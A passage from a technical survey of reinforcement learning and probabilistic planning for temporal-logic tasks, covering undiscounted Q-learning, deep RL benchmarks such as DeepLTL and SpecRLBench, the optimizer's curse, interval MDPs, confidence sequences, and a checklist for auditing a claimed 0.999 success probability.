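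The required number of simulations is also, in their words, "astronomically large". The formula for how often the agent must try each action contains the factor 1/p_k²ʳ, where r is the number of steps needed to capture nearly all of the success probability. With r = 10, this factor alone is 2²⁰⁰ at stage 10. The program they tested therefore runs far fewer simulations and replaces the test for being stuck in an end component with a rule of thumb, and the proof doesn't cover these changes.

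They ran the program on nine standard verification models, with ten trials each and a limit of 36 hours. In the median case, the policy settled at stage 2, after from 55 samples to 569 million, depending on the model. On the largest model, with 27,766 states, the program found a policy that always succeeds after visiting under 4 percent of the states. The bounds took much longer. On one model, they began to close only around stage 16, although the policy had been optimal since stage 2. At stage 2, the guess for the smallest probability is still 1/4, so the theory doesn't explain why the policies were already so good.

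### Q-learning without a discount

Palasamudram and colleagues' learner has to store an estimate for every possible transition, which takes a lot of memory on a large product MDP. Chang and Bansal's Quasar, from October 2026, stores only one value and one visit count for each state and action. It is ordinary Q-learning with the discount and the rewards taken out:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

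Goal states have a fixed value of 1, and all other terminal states have a fixed value of 0. Every other value starts at 0, and the true probabilities gradually spread backwards from the terminal states.

The usual proof that Q-learning converges relies on the discount factor to shrink errors. Chang and Bansal instead use T, the longest expected time to reach a terminal state from any state under any policy. If the algorithm could apply the exact Bellman equation, each update would multiply the error, suitably weighted, by at most 1 − 1/T. Sampling adds random noise to real updates, but the noise averages out if the agent keeps trying every action and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. In the doorbell example with the customer and the thief, T is a million rings, so progress can be as slow as it was for value iteration, but the user does not have to know or set T.

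The proof requires T to be finite, so there can be no end components among the non-terminal states. A courier that can wait breaks this assumption and might fall into the waiting trap again. Chang and Bansal address this by collapsing the end components first, which works for every MDP. But finding them requires knowing which transitions are possible, and a learner that starts with no model doesn't know this. Three of the nine models in their experiments contained end components, which they collapsed before training.

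The house with two doorbells, by contrast, satisfies the assumption because either bell may end the run, so Quasar will eventually learn which bell to ring. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem, because Quasar's guarantee sets no limit on how long the learning takes.

The order of updates strongly affects how many samples learning needs. In the simple version, information about the goal moves back by about one state per episode, and old estimates dilute it further. On a model whose goal is 76 steps from the start, the estimate was still 0 after 280 million samples, although every episode had reached the goal and the true value was 1. A second version saves each episode and replays it backwards, so a single episode can carry the goal's value to the start. On the same model, this version needed 215 samples.

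The next table compares this second version with the staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues. The third column comes from their experiments and gives the number of samples until the policy settled. The last two come from Chang and Bansal, who counted the samples until the estimated probability of success from the start state stayed within 0.01 of the true value.

| Model | P* | Staged: policy settled | Staged: value within 0.01 | Quasar: value within 0.01 |
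|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 1 | 55 | 28 million | 5 |
| ij.10 | 1 | 823,000 | not reached | 68 |
| consensus.2 | 1 | 397,000 | not reached | 100 |
| firewire | 1 | 3.4 million | not reached | 215 |
| philosophers.3 | 1 | 35,000 | not reached | at most 215 |
| rabin.3 | 1 | 454,000 | 930 million | 7 |
| pacman | 0.551 | 10 million | not reached | 10,000 |
| zeroconf | 0.00002 | 12,000 | not reached | 1 |
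| csma | 0.5 | 569 million | not reached | 10 million |

Most rows in the last two columns are weak evidence for Quasar's apparent enormous advantage. Chang and Bansal explain the tiny counts on the first six models with a theorem about models in which every possible ending is a goal. Every policy succeeds with probability 1 in such a model, so the learner has no better policy to find. On zeroconf, the true value is so small that Quasar's initial guess of 0 is already within 0.01 of it, and Quasar's final error of 0.00002 is as large as the value itself. The remaining models are pacman and csma, where Quasar needed 10,000 and 10 million samples, respectively.

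The staged algorithm estimates the value as the midpoint between its two bounds, and this estimate can stay inaccurate long after the policy is optimal. Chang and Bansal did not report how many samples Quasar needed to find an optimal policy, so the table can't show which algorithm learns a good policy sooner. An error of 0.01 is also too large to distinguish the courier's two routes, whose values differ by only 0.009.

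## How well deep reinforcement learning satisfies temporal-logic tasks

The learners in the previous section store a table with separate numbers for every state and action, which is impossible for a robot whose state includes joint angles and distance readings. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can also choose actions in states the agent has never visited. The convergence proofs for tables do not apply to these networks, so the evidence for these agents comes from experiments, nearly all of them in simulation.

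### One agent for many formulas

Most earlier methods train a new policy for each formula. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, train one network that receives the task as an input and can attempt formulas it has never seen:

1. The program translates the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and finds the paths that lead to a cycle with an accepting state.
2. It turns each path into a sequence of steps. Each step lists what the agent must reach and what it must avoid on the way.
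3. The agent follows the sequence with the highest estimated value until the automaton changes state, then chooses again.

In training, the agent practices random sequences, starting with short ones. It earns 1 for completing a sequence, −1 for touching something it should avoid, and 0 otherwise.

Jackermeier and Abate tested 16 tasks that end, such as "reach green, then yellow without touching blue, and visit magenta at some point". LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid of letters, ZoneEnv has a robot steering between colored zones, and FlatWorld is a plane with overlapping regions. One rival, LTL2Action, feeds the formula's syntax tree to a network. The other, GCRL-LTL, learns to reach single targets and strings them together. Averaged over the tasks in each environment, the success rates were:

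| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld (5 tasks) | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| ZoneEnv (6 tasks) | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| FlatWorld (5 tasks) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.97 |

DeepLTL's worst result on a single task was 0.86. It also did better than GCRL-LTL in a ZoneEnv layout designed to make one of two permitted targets much harder to reach safely. GCRL-LTL selected the harder target without accounting for the danger and succeeded in 9 percent of episodes, compared with 80 percent for DeepLTL.

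An agent that sees only its next subtask can fail even when it carries out every subtask perfectly. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) describes a grid where one-way conveyor belts lead into two rooms. Both rooms contain a parcel, but the agent also needs either a hammer or a wrench, depending on the task. Only one room has the right tool. An agent whose first instruction is "get a parcel" has to guess the room, so it succeeds at most half the time. The paper's agent, which receives information about the whole task, soon learned the optimal policy.

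In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) let the network take later subgoals into account while it pursues the current one. They also shorten the description of each step. For example, a list of four permitted combinations of facts might become "a and not c". This makes it easier for the agent to reuse what it has learned about a and c separately.

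### Unfamiliar formulas and harder robots

SpecRLBench reports weaker results for most of these agents. Guo and colleagues trained five methods in the same environments and tested them on formulas like those in training ("familiar" below) and on longer, unseen ones ("new"). Letter and Zone closely resemble LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, and Arm is a robot arm that moves between colored regions.

| Method | Letter, familiar | Letter, new | Zone, familiar | Zone, new | Arm, familiar | Arm, new |
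|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

RAD-embeddings pre-trains a network to represent automata. GenZ-LTL, which comes from the same group as the benchmark, treats avoidance as a hard constraint and gives the agent one subgoal at a time. Its lead is surprising given the conveyor-belt example. It probably leads because going to one colored zone in these environments rarely makes the next one unreachable. The ranking could well be different in a building with one-way doors.

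Some of the failures are only timeouts. An episode ends after 75 moves in Letter and 1,000 steps in Zone. DeepLTL succeeded in 70 percent of episodes on the new Letter formulas and broke a safety rule in 3 percent, so it ran out of time in the remaining 27 percent.

Longer tasks are harder partly because small risks accumulate, as they did for the patrol robot. Guo and colleagues found that success rates fell for several methods when the sequence grew from two subgoals to ten. Success rates also fell when a four-legged robot replaced a simple wheeled one, when a camera replaced distance sensors, and when the zones moved.

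When several robots acted at once, even GenZ-LTL succeeded in only 69 to 80 percent of episodes, though its policies had been trained for a single robot. *SpecMAGIC* (2026) trains agents for such team tasks and reports higher success and fewer violations than ACC-MARL, an earlier multi-agent method, including on unseen tasks with longer sequences.

### Getting any reward at all

A temporal-logic task may give no reward until the agent has completed it, and an untrained agent may never get that far by accident. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) gives the example of a car that must brake from 10 meters per second and stop in a parking area. The only constant decelerations that succeed are those between 2.5 and 5 meters per second squared. A learner that brakes too gently therefore gets almost no indication that it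 should brake harder.

The method makes the boundaries of regions gradual, so a car just outside the parking area counts as partly inside, and the automaton has a probability for each of its states instead of being in one definite state. The simulator can then calculate how a small change in any action would change the reward.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, where a cart swings a pole through target heights, and on three simulated legged robots, Hopper, Cheetah and Ant, which had to stay upright, speed up and then stop. Two algorithms that use the simulator's gradients, SHAC and AHAC, scored above 0.8 on CartPole and Hopper within 20 million steps, and above 0.9 on Cheetah. They also tested two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC. PPO needed 100 million steps to converge on Hopper and settled on worse policies for Cheetah and Ant. SAC earned no meaningful reward on CartPole.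 When SHAC and AHAC were given the ordinary, unblurred rewards, neither learned a reasonable policy for Cheetah or Ant.

These scores are discounted returns, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90 percent of runs satisfied the formula.

*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) avoids using the automaton, which can be too large to build. One network, the predictor, uses everything the agent has done so far to estimate its chance of completing the task. A second network, the actor, uses the predictor's internal features to choose actions. On a simulated four-legged robot, a simple classifier could recover the true automaton state from those features more than 99 percent of the time.

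On that robot's patrol task, Actor-Predictor earned an average reward of 0.091, against 0.072 for CyclER and 0.057 for LCER, two methods that receive the automaton state. It was also the slowest to converge. In a grid world, the agent had to do one errand n times and then another errand n times, with n as large as possible. No finite automaton can count without limit, so CyclER received one that stopped at 15. Four of five Actor-Predictor runs reached n = 9 and the fifth stayed at 1, while CyclER reached 2. Brozovich and colleagues report rewards and counts rather than satisfaction rates, so their results can't be compared directly with DeepLTL's.

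Another option is to change the specification. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which breaks a task into links between regions and looks for links the agent fails to learn. It then tries four repairs in turn: trimming the target or safe region, adding a waypoint, restricting where the link starts, and finding a detour. In a nine-room grid, excluding a trap from the goal region raised success from 15 to 85 percent, and adding a waypoint to a long route raised it from 20 to 90 percent.

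On a 100-room grid, AutoSpec raised the success rate of a learning algorithm called DiRL from nearly 0 to about 60 percent. AutoSpec failed with another algorithm, LSTS, because LSTS never completed some of the links and AutoSpec had no successful runs to learn from.

Every run that satisfies AutoSpec's refined specification also satisfies the original, so refinement can lower the best achievable probability of satisfaction but cannot raise it. Refinement makes a good policy easier to find, but it may rule out the best one.

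### Endless tasks in finite episodes

An experiment cannot run forever, so Jackermeier and Abate measure patrolling by how many rounds DeepLTL completes in an episode. For "eventually stay in blue forever", they count how many steps the robot stays in blue after committing to remain there. DeepLTL averaged 563 steps and GCRL-LTL averaged 266. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports a "satisfaction probability" averaged over test runs for tasks it calls finite-horizon, but one of them requires always keeping a pole upright and returning to a position again and again, which no finite run can confirm.

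For endless tasks, SpecRLBench reports rounds completed and safety violations but no success rate. On patrols in Zone, DeepLTL broke a safety rule in 34 percent of episodes and GenZ-LTL in 4 percent. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. If GenZ-LTL's risk is the same at every step, the robot would get through 10,000 steps without a violation about 66 percent of the time and 100,000 steps less than 2 percent of the time, and its probability of patrolling safely forever would be 0. If all the risk comes in the first few moves, that probability could be as high as 0.96. The published violation rate is consistent with both cases.

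### What a measured 99 percent means

Even for tasks that end, a success rate is only as precise as the number of test episodes allows. Suppose 99 percent of episodes succeed. Standard 95 percent confidence intervals for the true probability are:

| Test episodes | Failures seen | Plausible true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.946 to 0.9997 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.977 to 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.982 to 0.995 |
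| 2,500 | 25 | 0.985 to 0.994 |

A measured success rate of 99 percent over 100 episodes is consistent with either of the courier's routes, "direct", which succeeds with probability 0.99, or "careful", which succeeds with probability 0.999. A courier that always takes the direct route would complete all 100 deliveries more than a third of the time.

SpecRLBench runs 500 episodes per result and DeepLTL runs 2,500, but both split them across five separately trained networks. An average success rate of 0.99 could therefore mean that four networks never fail and the fifth fails one time in twenty. Scores are also rounded, so a DeepLTL score of 1.00 over 2,500 episodes could include up to 12 failures.

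### The learning signal near certainty

A learner that succeeds almost every time rarely sees the failures it needs to learn from, and its evaluator rarely sees them either. None of these experiments includes a choice between a route that succeeds with probability 0.99 and one that succeeds with probability 0.999, so what follows is inferred from the training rules.

Brozovich and colleagues train their actor with a version of GRPO, which scores each episode against the average of its batch. If each episode simply succeeds or fails, a batch of 512 episodes, the size used for their four-legged robot, contains about five failures when the success probability is 0.99. At 0.999, about 60 percent of batches contain no failures, so every episode in them is exactly average and the actor learns nothing from them. When a single episode fails, it gets a weight of about −23 and each success gets about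 +0.04. The update then depends heavily on that one episode, in which most of the actions probably had nothing to do with the failure.

The predictor may also become less informative. The proof that its features identify the automaton state assumes that the chances of success from different automaton states differ by more than four times the predictor's error. If the agent succeeds with probability at least 0.99 from every state where success is still possible, the chances from those states differ by at most 0.01, so the proof applies only if the predictor's error is below 0.0025.

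Telling the courier's two routes apart takes roughly a thousand trials of each, and telling a success probability of 0.999 from one of 0.9999 takes about ten times as many. A learner adjusts its policy in many small steps, most of which change the risk by far less than these differences. But a change in speed shows up in every successful episode, so discounting gives the learner a much clearer signal to be quick than to be safe.

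Discounting can also favor the riskier policy, as it did for the courier. DeepLTL uses a discount factor of 0.998 in ZoneEnv, where its successful runs take between 106 and 303 steps on average. Its rewards are 1 for success and −1 for a violation. If violations happen at about the time success otherwise would, a route with a 0.999 probability of success has a lower expected discounted return than one with a 0.99 probability when it takes ten or more extra steps. In LetterWorld, where the discount factor is 0.94, one extra step is enough. Jackermeier and Abate explicitly accept this kind of trade-off because they want efficient agents, even if the probability of success drops slightly.

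For endless tasks, a discount factor closer to 1 may not help. The DeepLTL paper adapts an example from Voloshin and colleagues in which ordinary discounting ranks an action that succeeds with probability 0.99 above one that always succeeds. This happens for every discount factor above about 0.01, because the riskier action earns rewards twice as often. Eventual discounting correctly ranks the action that always succeeds higher, but the paper leaves testing it with DeepLTL to future work.

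DeepLTL also uses a threshold that is too coarse for small risks. While following a path through the automaton, it avoids a deviation only if the deviation would lower the estimated value by at least 0.4. Guo and colleagues point out that such thresholds are hard to set because the right value may vary from task to task.

Rewarding an agent more for satisfying a task by a wider margin can also lead it to choose a policy that is less likely to succeed. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that usually succeeds by a large margin but sometimes narrowly fails can outscore one that always succeeds by a small margin. If a wide-margin success earns 1, a narrow success earns 0.5 and a near miss earns about 0, a courier would choose a route that usually succeeds by a wide margin over one that always narrowly succeeds, even if the first route failed 49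 percent of the time.

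## Checking whether a reported success probability can be believed

Suppose a planner reports that its courier will deliver a parcel with probability 0.999. A solver that computes lower and upper bounds can confirm that 0.999 is correct for the model, but the model may be wrong. Its probabilities usually come from a limited number of trials, and the planner chose the policy because it looked best in those same trials. The model may also omit a way the delivery can fail.

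### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose a delivery company sends 100 test parcels along each of ten routes and chooses the route that loses the fewest. Every route actually delivers a parcel with probability 0.95. The measured success rate of any one route is an unbiased estimate of that probability, but the highest of the ten rates averages about 0.98 because the company picks whichever route happened to be luckiest. The company will therefore expect to lose about 2 percent of its parcels on the chosen route, when the true loss rate is 5 percent.

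Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They simulated a choice among three options. When all three had the same true value, the chosen option fell short of its estimate by 0.85 standard errors on average. This shortfall shrinks as the gaps between the true values widen. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed an error in the simulation and raised the average shortfall for gaps of one standard error from 0.22 to 0.54 standard errors.

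Choosing among plans with 100 tests is especially unreliable when the plans are very safe. Their success probabilities often differ by only a few thousandths, which 100 tests can't detect, so the choice is mostly luck.

A planner makes such a choice in every state. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, mentions a paper on the same problem in multilevel decision trees, which alternate between choices and chance events as plans do. Suppose a delivery has five legs and, as before, the company picks the route with the highest estimate from ten equally good ones for each leg. The five chosen estimates multiply to about 0.91, but the true probability of delivery is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77.

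The simplest remedy is to test the chosen plan again and ignore the results used to select it. The new estimate is unbiased because it did not influence the choice.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which combines each estimate with what the company knew beforehand. If similar routes have succeeded 95 percent of the time, and the company gives that experience the weight of 300 trials, then a route with 98 successes in 100 tests gets an estimate of (285 + 98)/400, or about 0.958. A hierarchical version estimates the weight from the test results. If the results for the ten routes differ no more than chance would explain, it moves all the estimates close to their average.

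Confidence intervals also need correcting when an option was chosen because it did best. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops intervals that remain valid in this case. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) addresses the bias this selection causes in randomized experiments, where people often adopt the treatment with the best result.

### What a run without failures proves

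If a route fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence. A hundred perfect deliveries are therefore consistent with a failure rate of about 3 percent. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010) derives the same rule from a Bayesian prior in which every failure rate is equally likely.

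To support a claim of 0.999, a courier needs 2,995 deliveries without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 deliveries, and two raise it to about 6,300. A route whose success probability is exactly 0.999 has only a 5 percent chance of passing the failure-free test, while a route at 0.9999 has about a 74 percent chance. The test is therefore likely to confirm 0.999 only for a route that is considerably safer than that.

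The rule also applies only if nobody selected the route for its clean record. If ten routes each fail 3 percent of the time, the chance that at least one passes 100 tests without a failure is 39 percent. For the best of ten routes, a cautious upper bound on the failure rate is about 5.3/n instead of 3/n.

### Small errors in long plans

A 100-step plan succeeds with probability 0.999 if each step fails about once in 100,000 times. If the true failure rate per step is higher by one in 10,000, the plan succeeds with probability 0.989, so it is eleven times as likely to fail as the planner reported.

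Loops can magnify errors even more. In the earlier doorbell example, the courier succeeds with probability 0.9. If the thief's probability at each ring were higher by one in a million, the courier's probability of success would fall to 0.45.

### Letting nature choose the worst probabilities

One way to allow for such errors is to give each transition probability a range instead of a single value. The result is an interval MDP. The planner imagines an opponent, usually called nature, who picks the actual probabilities from these ranges to make the agent fail. It then looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result:

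V(s) = max over actions a of min over allowed T of Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′).

The worst-case probabilities must add up to 1, so the calculation can't independently set every bad outcome to its maximum and every good outcome to its minimum. It first gives each outcome its lower limit. It then adds the remaining probability to the outcome with the lowest value until that outcome reaches its upper limit, then to the next lowest, until no probability remains.

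Suppose an action can take the courier to the goal, to a depot from which it succeeds with probability 0.8, or to a dead end:

| Outcome | Value | Allowed range | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Depot | 0.8 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Dead end | 0 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.01 |

The lower limits add up to 0.911, which leaves 0.089 to assign. In the worst case, 0.009 of this goes to the dead end, 0.07 to the depot, and the remaining 0.01 to the goal. The guaranteed success probability is therefore 0.91 + 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.974. With the most favorable probabilities, it would be about 0.995.

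Robust value iteration repeats this calculation for every action in every state, keeps the action with the highest guaranteed value, and updates the state's value to match. As values change, the worst-case ranking of outcomes may also change in the next round.

*Fast Reachability Analysis for Uncertain SSPs* (Buffet, 2005) uses this kind of game for problems that minimize expected cost. It focuses on finding the states from which the agent can still reach the goal. This is difficult when some transitions have a lower limit of 0, because nature can then rule out some of them. For example, if an action has three possible outcomes, each with a probability between 0 and 0.6, nature can rule out any one of them but not two, because the remaining outcome would then need a probability of 1.

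Checking every such combination can take a long time, so Buffet first analyzes two ordinary graphs, one with the transitions that are certainly possible and one with those that might be. Only states that these graphs leave undecided need the full analysis. On a sailing problem with 6,400 states, this cut the reachability analysis from 168 seconds to 0.45. The ranges came from 1,000 samples of each action in each state. Even so, the planner often got stuck in regions that were very hard to leave, and Buffet had to assume that any transition with a lower limit below 0.01 might never occur.

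Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, extend interval models to all LTL tasks. They call a model stable if every transition is either impossible or has a probability with a lower bound above 0. The probabilities can then vary within their intervals without changing which transitions are possible, so the planner can find the accepting end components as in an ordinary MDP and maximize the guaranteed probability of reaching them.

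This shortcut can fail in an unstable model. In one of their examples, the policy most likely to reach a state where success is certain succeeds with probability 1/3, while another policy guarantees at least 2/3. Under the second policy, nature can keep the agent from reaching that state only by sending it around a loop forever, which also satisfies the task.

For stable models, the first of Bahmani and colleagues' two algorithms is interval iteration with nature's choices included. In one example, the upper bound stays at 1 while the lower bound settles at 0.1, so they shrink the upper bound slightly in every round to make the procedure stop. The result never exceeds the true guaranteed value and can be as close to it as desired if the shrinking factor is close enough to 1, but the theorem doesn't give a suitable factor.

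The second algorithm is exact. It fixes nature's probabilities, finds the agent's best policy with a linear program, recalculates nature's worst-case probabilities for the resulting values, and repeats. On a model with 1,600 states, it converged after about five rounds. Both algorithms handled drone models with up to 14.9 million transitions and spacecraft models with up to 6 million.

### Bounds that stay valid while data accumulate

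The ranges in an interval model often come from statistical model checking, which samples the system, calculates a confidence interval for each transition probability, and solves the resulting interval MDP. If the bounds on the success probability are too far apart, the program collects more samples and repeats the calculation.

Repeating a test until it passes can invalidate the stated confidence. Suppose a tester restarts the count after each failure and stops once 2,995 deliveries in a row succeed. A route with a success probability of only 0.998 would still pass, after about 200,000 deliveries on average.

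In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove that if someone keeps recalculating a standard 95 percent interval as data arrive, the interval will, with probability 1, exclude the true value at some point. They found that most earlier work on the subject makes the mistake of relying on such intervals, including Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi's method for LTL tasks.

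Ashok and colleagues' 2019 method avoids the mistake by dividing the permitted error among the checks, giving each check half as much as the one before. This is valid but wasteful. If the checks are equally spaced, the intervals never shrink to zero, because each check requires higher confidence than the last, which cancels out the benefit of the extra data. A bug in the original program also kept it from dividing the error properly.

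A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95 percent confidence, are all correct at once, however long sampling continues. One version works like a bet against each candidate failure rate q:

1. Before each trial, predict the result from the earlier trials.
2. After the trial, divide the probability that this prediction gave to the actual result by the probability that q gave to it.
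3. Multiply these ratios together over all the trials so far.
4. Discard q if the product ever reaches 20.

If q is the true rate, the product has an expected value of 1 after every trial. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The tester can therefore check the results after every trial and stop once the interval is narrow enough.

This freedom requires more data. If the predictions start from the assumption that all failure rates are equally likely, the tester needs about 12,400 failure-free deliveries to rule out every rate of 0.001 or more, compared with 2,995 for a test with a length fixed in advance. A starting assumption that favors low failure rates would reduce the number.

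Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on standard models, in 320 combinations of model and method. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 120 seconds each. Their best method needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as whichever method did best on each model, while their corrected version of the 2019 method needed 50 times as many. Their best method bounds the average value of the next state directly instead of bounding each transition probability separately, which avoids some unnecessary pessimism.

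### Plans that take learning into account

Interval methods allow a probability to take any value in a range, without treating some values as more likely than others. A Bayesian planner keeps a belief about how likely each model is and includes that belief in the state. Suppose a courier can cross a frozen lake or take a bridge that succeeds with probability 0.95. The ice is equally likely to be thick, in which case it always holds, or thin, in which case it always breaks. Dropping a stone on the ice reveals which. The courier should drop the stone, cross if the ice holds and take the bridge if it doesn't, for a success probability of 0.975. If the state included only the courier's position, dropping the stone would leave it unchanged, so the planner would find no benefit in doing so.

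*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* applies this idea to LTL. Each state in the plan combines the agent's position, its belief and the state of the automaton. For small models, the belief consists of counts of where each action has led. Before each move, the program draws many possible models from the belief and searches ahead in each one, updating the belief and the automaton along the way. It abandons a branch when the automaton can no longer accept. It then takes the action with the best average result.

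Tests of the method used a slippery 10 × 10 grid and a pole-balancing task. In one grid task, the agent had to visit two places in order and avoid a third. The Bayesian agent succeeded 99.4 percent of the time after 75 training episodes, while a comparable model-free method reached 96.8 percent after 125. On a task with three places to visit in order, their success rates were 99.8 and 99.5 percent, respectively. When the search ignored the automaton state, success on the three-place task fell to 8 percent.

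A cautious version rejects an action if the learned model gives it too high a chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. Over 40 training episodes, it reduced the average number of violations from 21.5 to 18.7. This difference is about as large as the reported spread in each average, so the evidence for the benefit is weak.

A success probability calculated this way is an average over the models the agent considers possible. If the agent gives equal weight to a model in which a plan always works and one in which it works 90 percent of the time, it will report 0.95. That average may be the right basis for a decision, but it doesn't guarantee a 95 percent success rate, because the plan works only 90 percent of the time if the second model is correct.

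### How much disturbance breaks a strategy

Two plans with the same success probability can differ in how well they withstand events outside the model. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* gives the example of a drone that can fly close to some trees or keep its distance. Without wind, both routes are certain to reach the target. But a single gust could push the drone into the trees on the closer route, while the other leaves room to recover.

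The paper measures this with a breaking point, the smallest number of disturbances that can stop a strategy from meeting its required success probability. A disturbance replaces the agent's chosen action with another, and an opponent decides when to use one. The worst-case breaking point is the number of disturbances the opponent must have available, and the expected breaking point is the average number it uses.

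In one example, the agent must reach the goal with probability above 0.4. Preventing this can take two disturbances, so the worst-case breaking point is 2. The opponent needs the second only occasionally, so the expected breaking point is 1.1. If no finite number of disturbances is enough, the paper measures how often they must occur.

The breaking point requires no estimate of how likely a disturbance is, which is useful for rare faults. For the same reason, it can't replace a success probability. A strategy that fails after one lightning strike may still be safer than one that fails after three gusts of wind. The paper provides algorithms and proofs but no experiments on realistic systems.

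### Failures missing from the model

None of these calculations helps with a failure that the model doesn't contain. Suppose "careful" has only two outcomes in the model, delivery and loss in the river, but a neighbor sometimes steals parcels from the doorstep. Widening the probability range for the river only moves probability between those two outcomes, so theft still has probability 0, even in the worst case.

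Bahmani and colleagues argue that models learned from data are naturally stable, because every observed transition gets a positive probability. But a possible transition that nobody has observed gets probability 0, so the learned graph may be stable and wrong. Kueffner and colleagues assume that the user knows which transitions are possible, or at least a minimum probability for every possible transition. Without such knowledge, no finite sample can rule out a rare transition that decides the outcome, as the two-doorbell example showed.

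One partial remedy is to give every action an extra outcome, "something else", that leads to a dead end. If n trials of an action have produced no unlisted outcome, the probability of "something else" can range from 0 to 3/n. After 3,000 such trials of "careful", for instance, it could be as high as 0.001, which would lower the guaranteed success probability from 0.999 to about 0.998.

The extra outcome makes the model unstable, because the outcome's probability has a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit above 0. It also reduces the guaranteed value of every endless patrol to 0, since the worst case can include a small risk at each step. The 3/n limit is valid only if the trials resemble real use. For example, a simulator that doesn't model thieves will never produce a theft, however many deliveries it runs.

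### When caution misleads

Worst-case ranges can make every plan look poor. Suppose a route has 20 legs and each has been tried 1,000 times without a failure. The upper bound on each leg's failure rate is 0.003. If all 20 rates may equal this maximum at once, the guaranteed success probability is 0.997²⁰, or about 0.94. But if the whole route succeeded only 94 percent of the time, 1,000 perfect trials of every leg would be almost impossible. Analyzing the legs together gives a lower bound of 0.997 on the route's success probability from the same data.

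Excessive caution can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose an old route has failed 200 times in 10,000 trials and a new one has never failed in 100. The upper bounds on their failure rates are about 2.2 and 3 percent, so a worst-case planner chooses the old route. But if all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is about 1 percent for the new route and 2 percent for the old one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative bounds may backfire in this way when used in later decisions. It recommends using all the available information and considering the full range of uncertainty.

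Assuming that the transition probabilities for each state and action can vary independently can also make the guaranteed success probability too pessimistic. Suppose a courier has to cross two bridges, and the wind makes exactly one of them risky. The courier crosses the risky bridge with probability 0.9 and the other with certainty, so the chance of crossing both is 0.9. An interval model that gives each bridge a range from 0.9 to 1 allows both to be risky, which lowers the guaranteed value to 0.81. Buffet acknowledges that this assumption admits additional models and makes the result more pessimistic.

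Assuming independence can also make a plan look too safe. If two couriers carry copies of a document and each fails 3 percent of the time, the probability that both fail appears to be 0.0009, which would support a claimed success probability of 0.999. But if a snowstorm stops both couriers on 2 percent of days, the true success probability is at most 0.98.

### Auditing a claimed 0.999

An auditor can check a claimed success probability of 0.999 in the following order. The checks for a badly defined task or a missing failure come first because later calculations can't correct either problem.

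1. Establish what counts as success, over what period and under what conditions. A probability of 0.999 per delivery means about a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in 1,000 deliveries.
2. List the ways the task can fail, using accident records and the experience of people who do the work. Check that each one is in the model.
3. Fix the policy and calculate its success probability separately, with bounds on both sides. The gap between them should be much smaller than 0.001.
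4. Find out how many plans the planner compared and whether the estimate comes from the data used to choose among them. If it does, test the chosen plan again.
5. Count the trials. A test of fixed length needs 2,995 successes without a failure. If the testers could stop whenever the results looked good enough, ask for a confidence sequence.
6. Look for shared causes, such as weather, a common power supply or a defect in the simulator. Test under those conditions or model the cause explicitly.
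7. Replace uncertain probabilities with ranges and calculate the guaranteed value. If it falls below 0.999, narrow one range at a time to find out which matter most, and collect more data on those.
8. Force one wrong action at each important point in the plan and recalculate. If a single disturbance is enough to ruin the plan, find out how often such disturbances happen.
9. Report the range that the evidence supports, along with the assumptions behind it. If the trials support only 0.99, the claim should be 0.99.

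## What each objective does when success is nearly certain

If the audit supports the claim and a courier's chance of success really is 0.999, the residual risk is 0.001. The objectives described so far differ greatly in what a planner using them would give up to reduce that risk.

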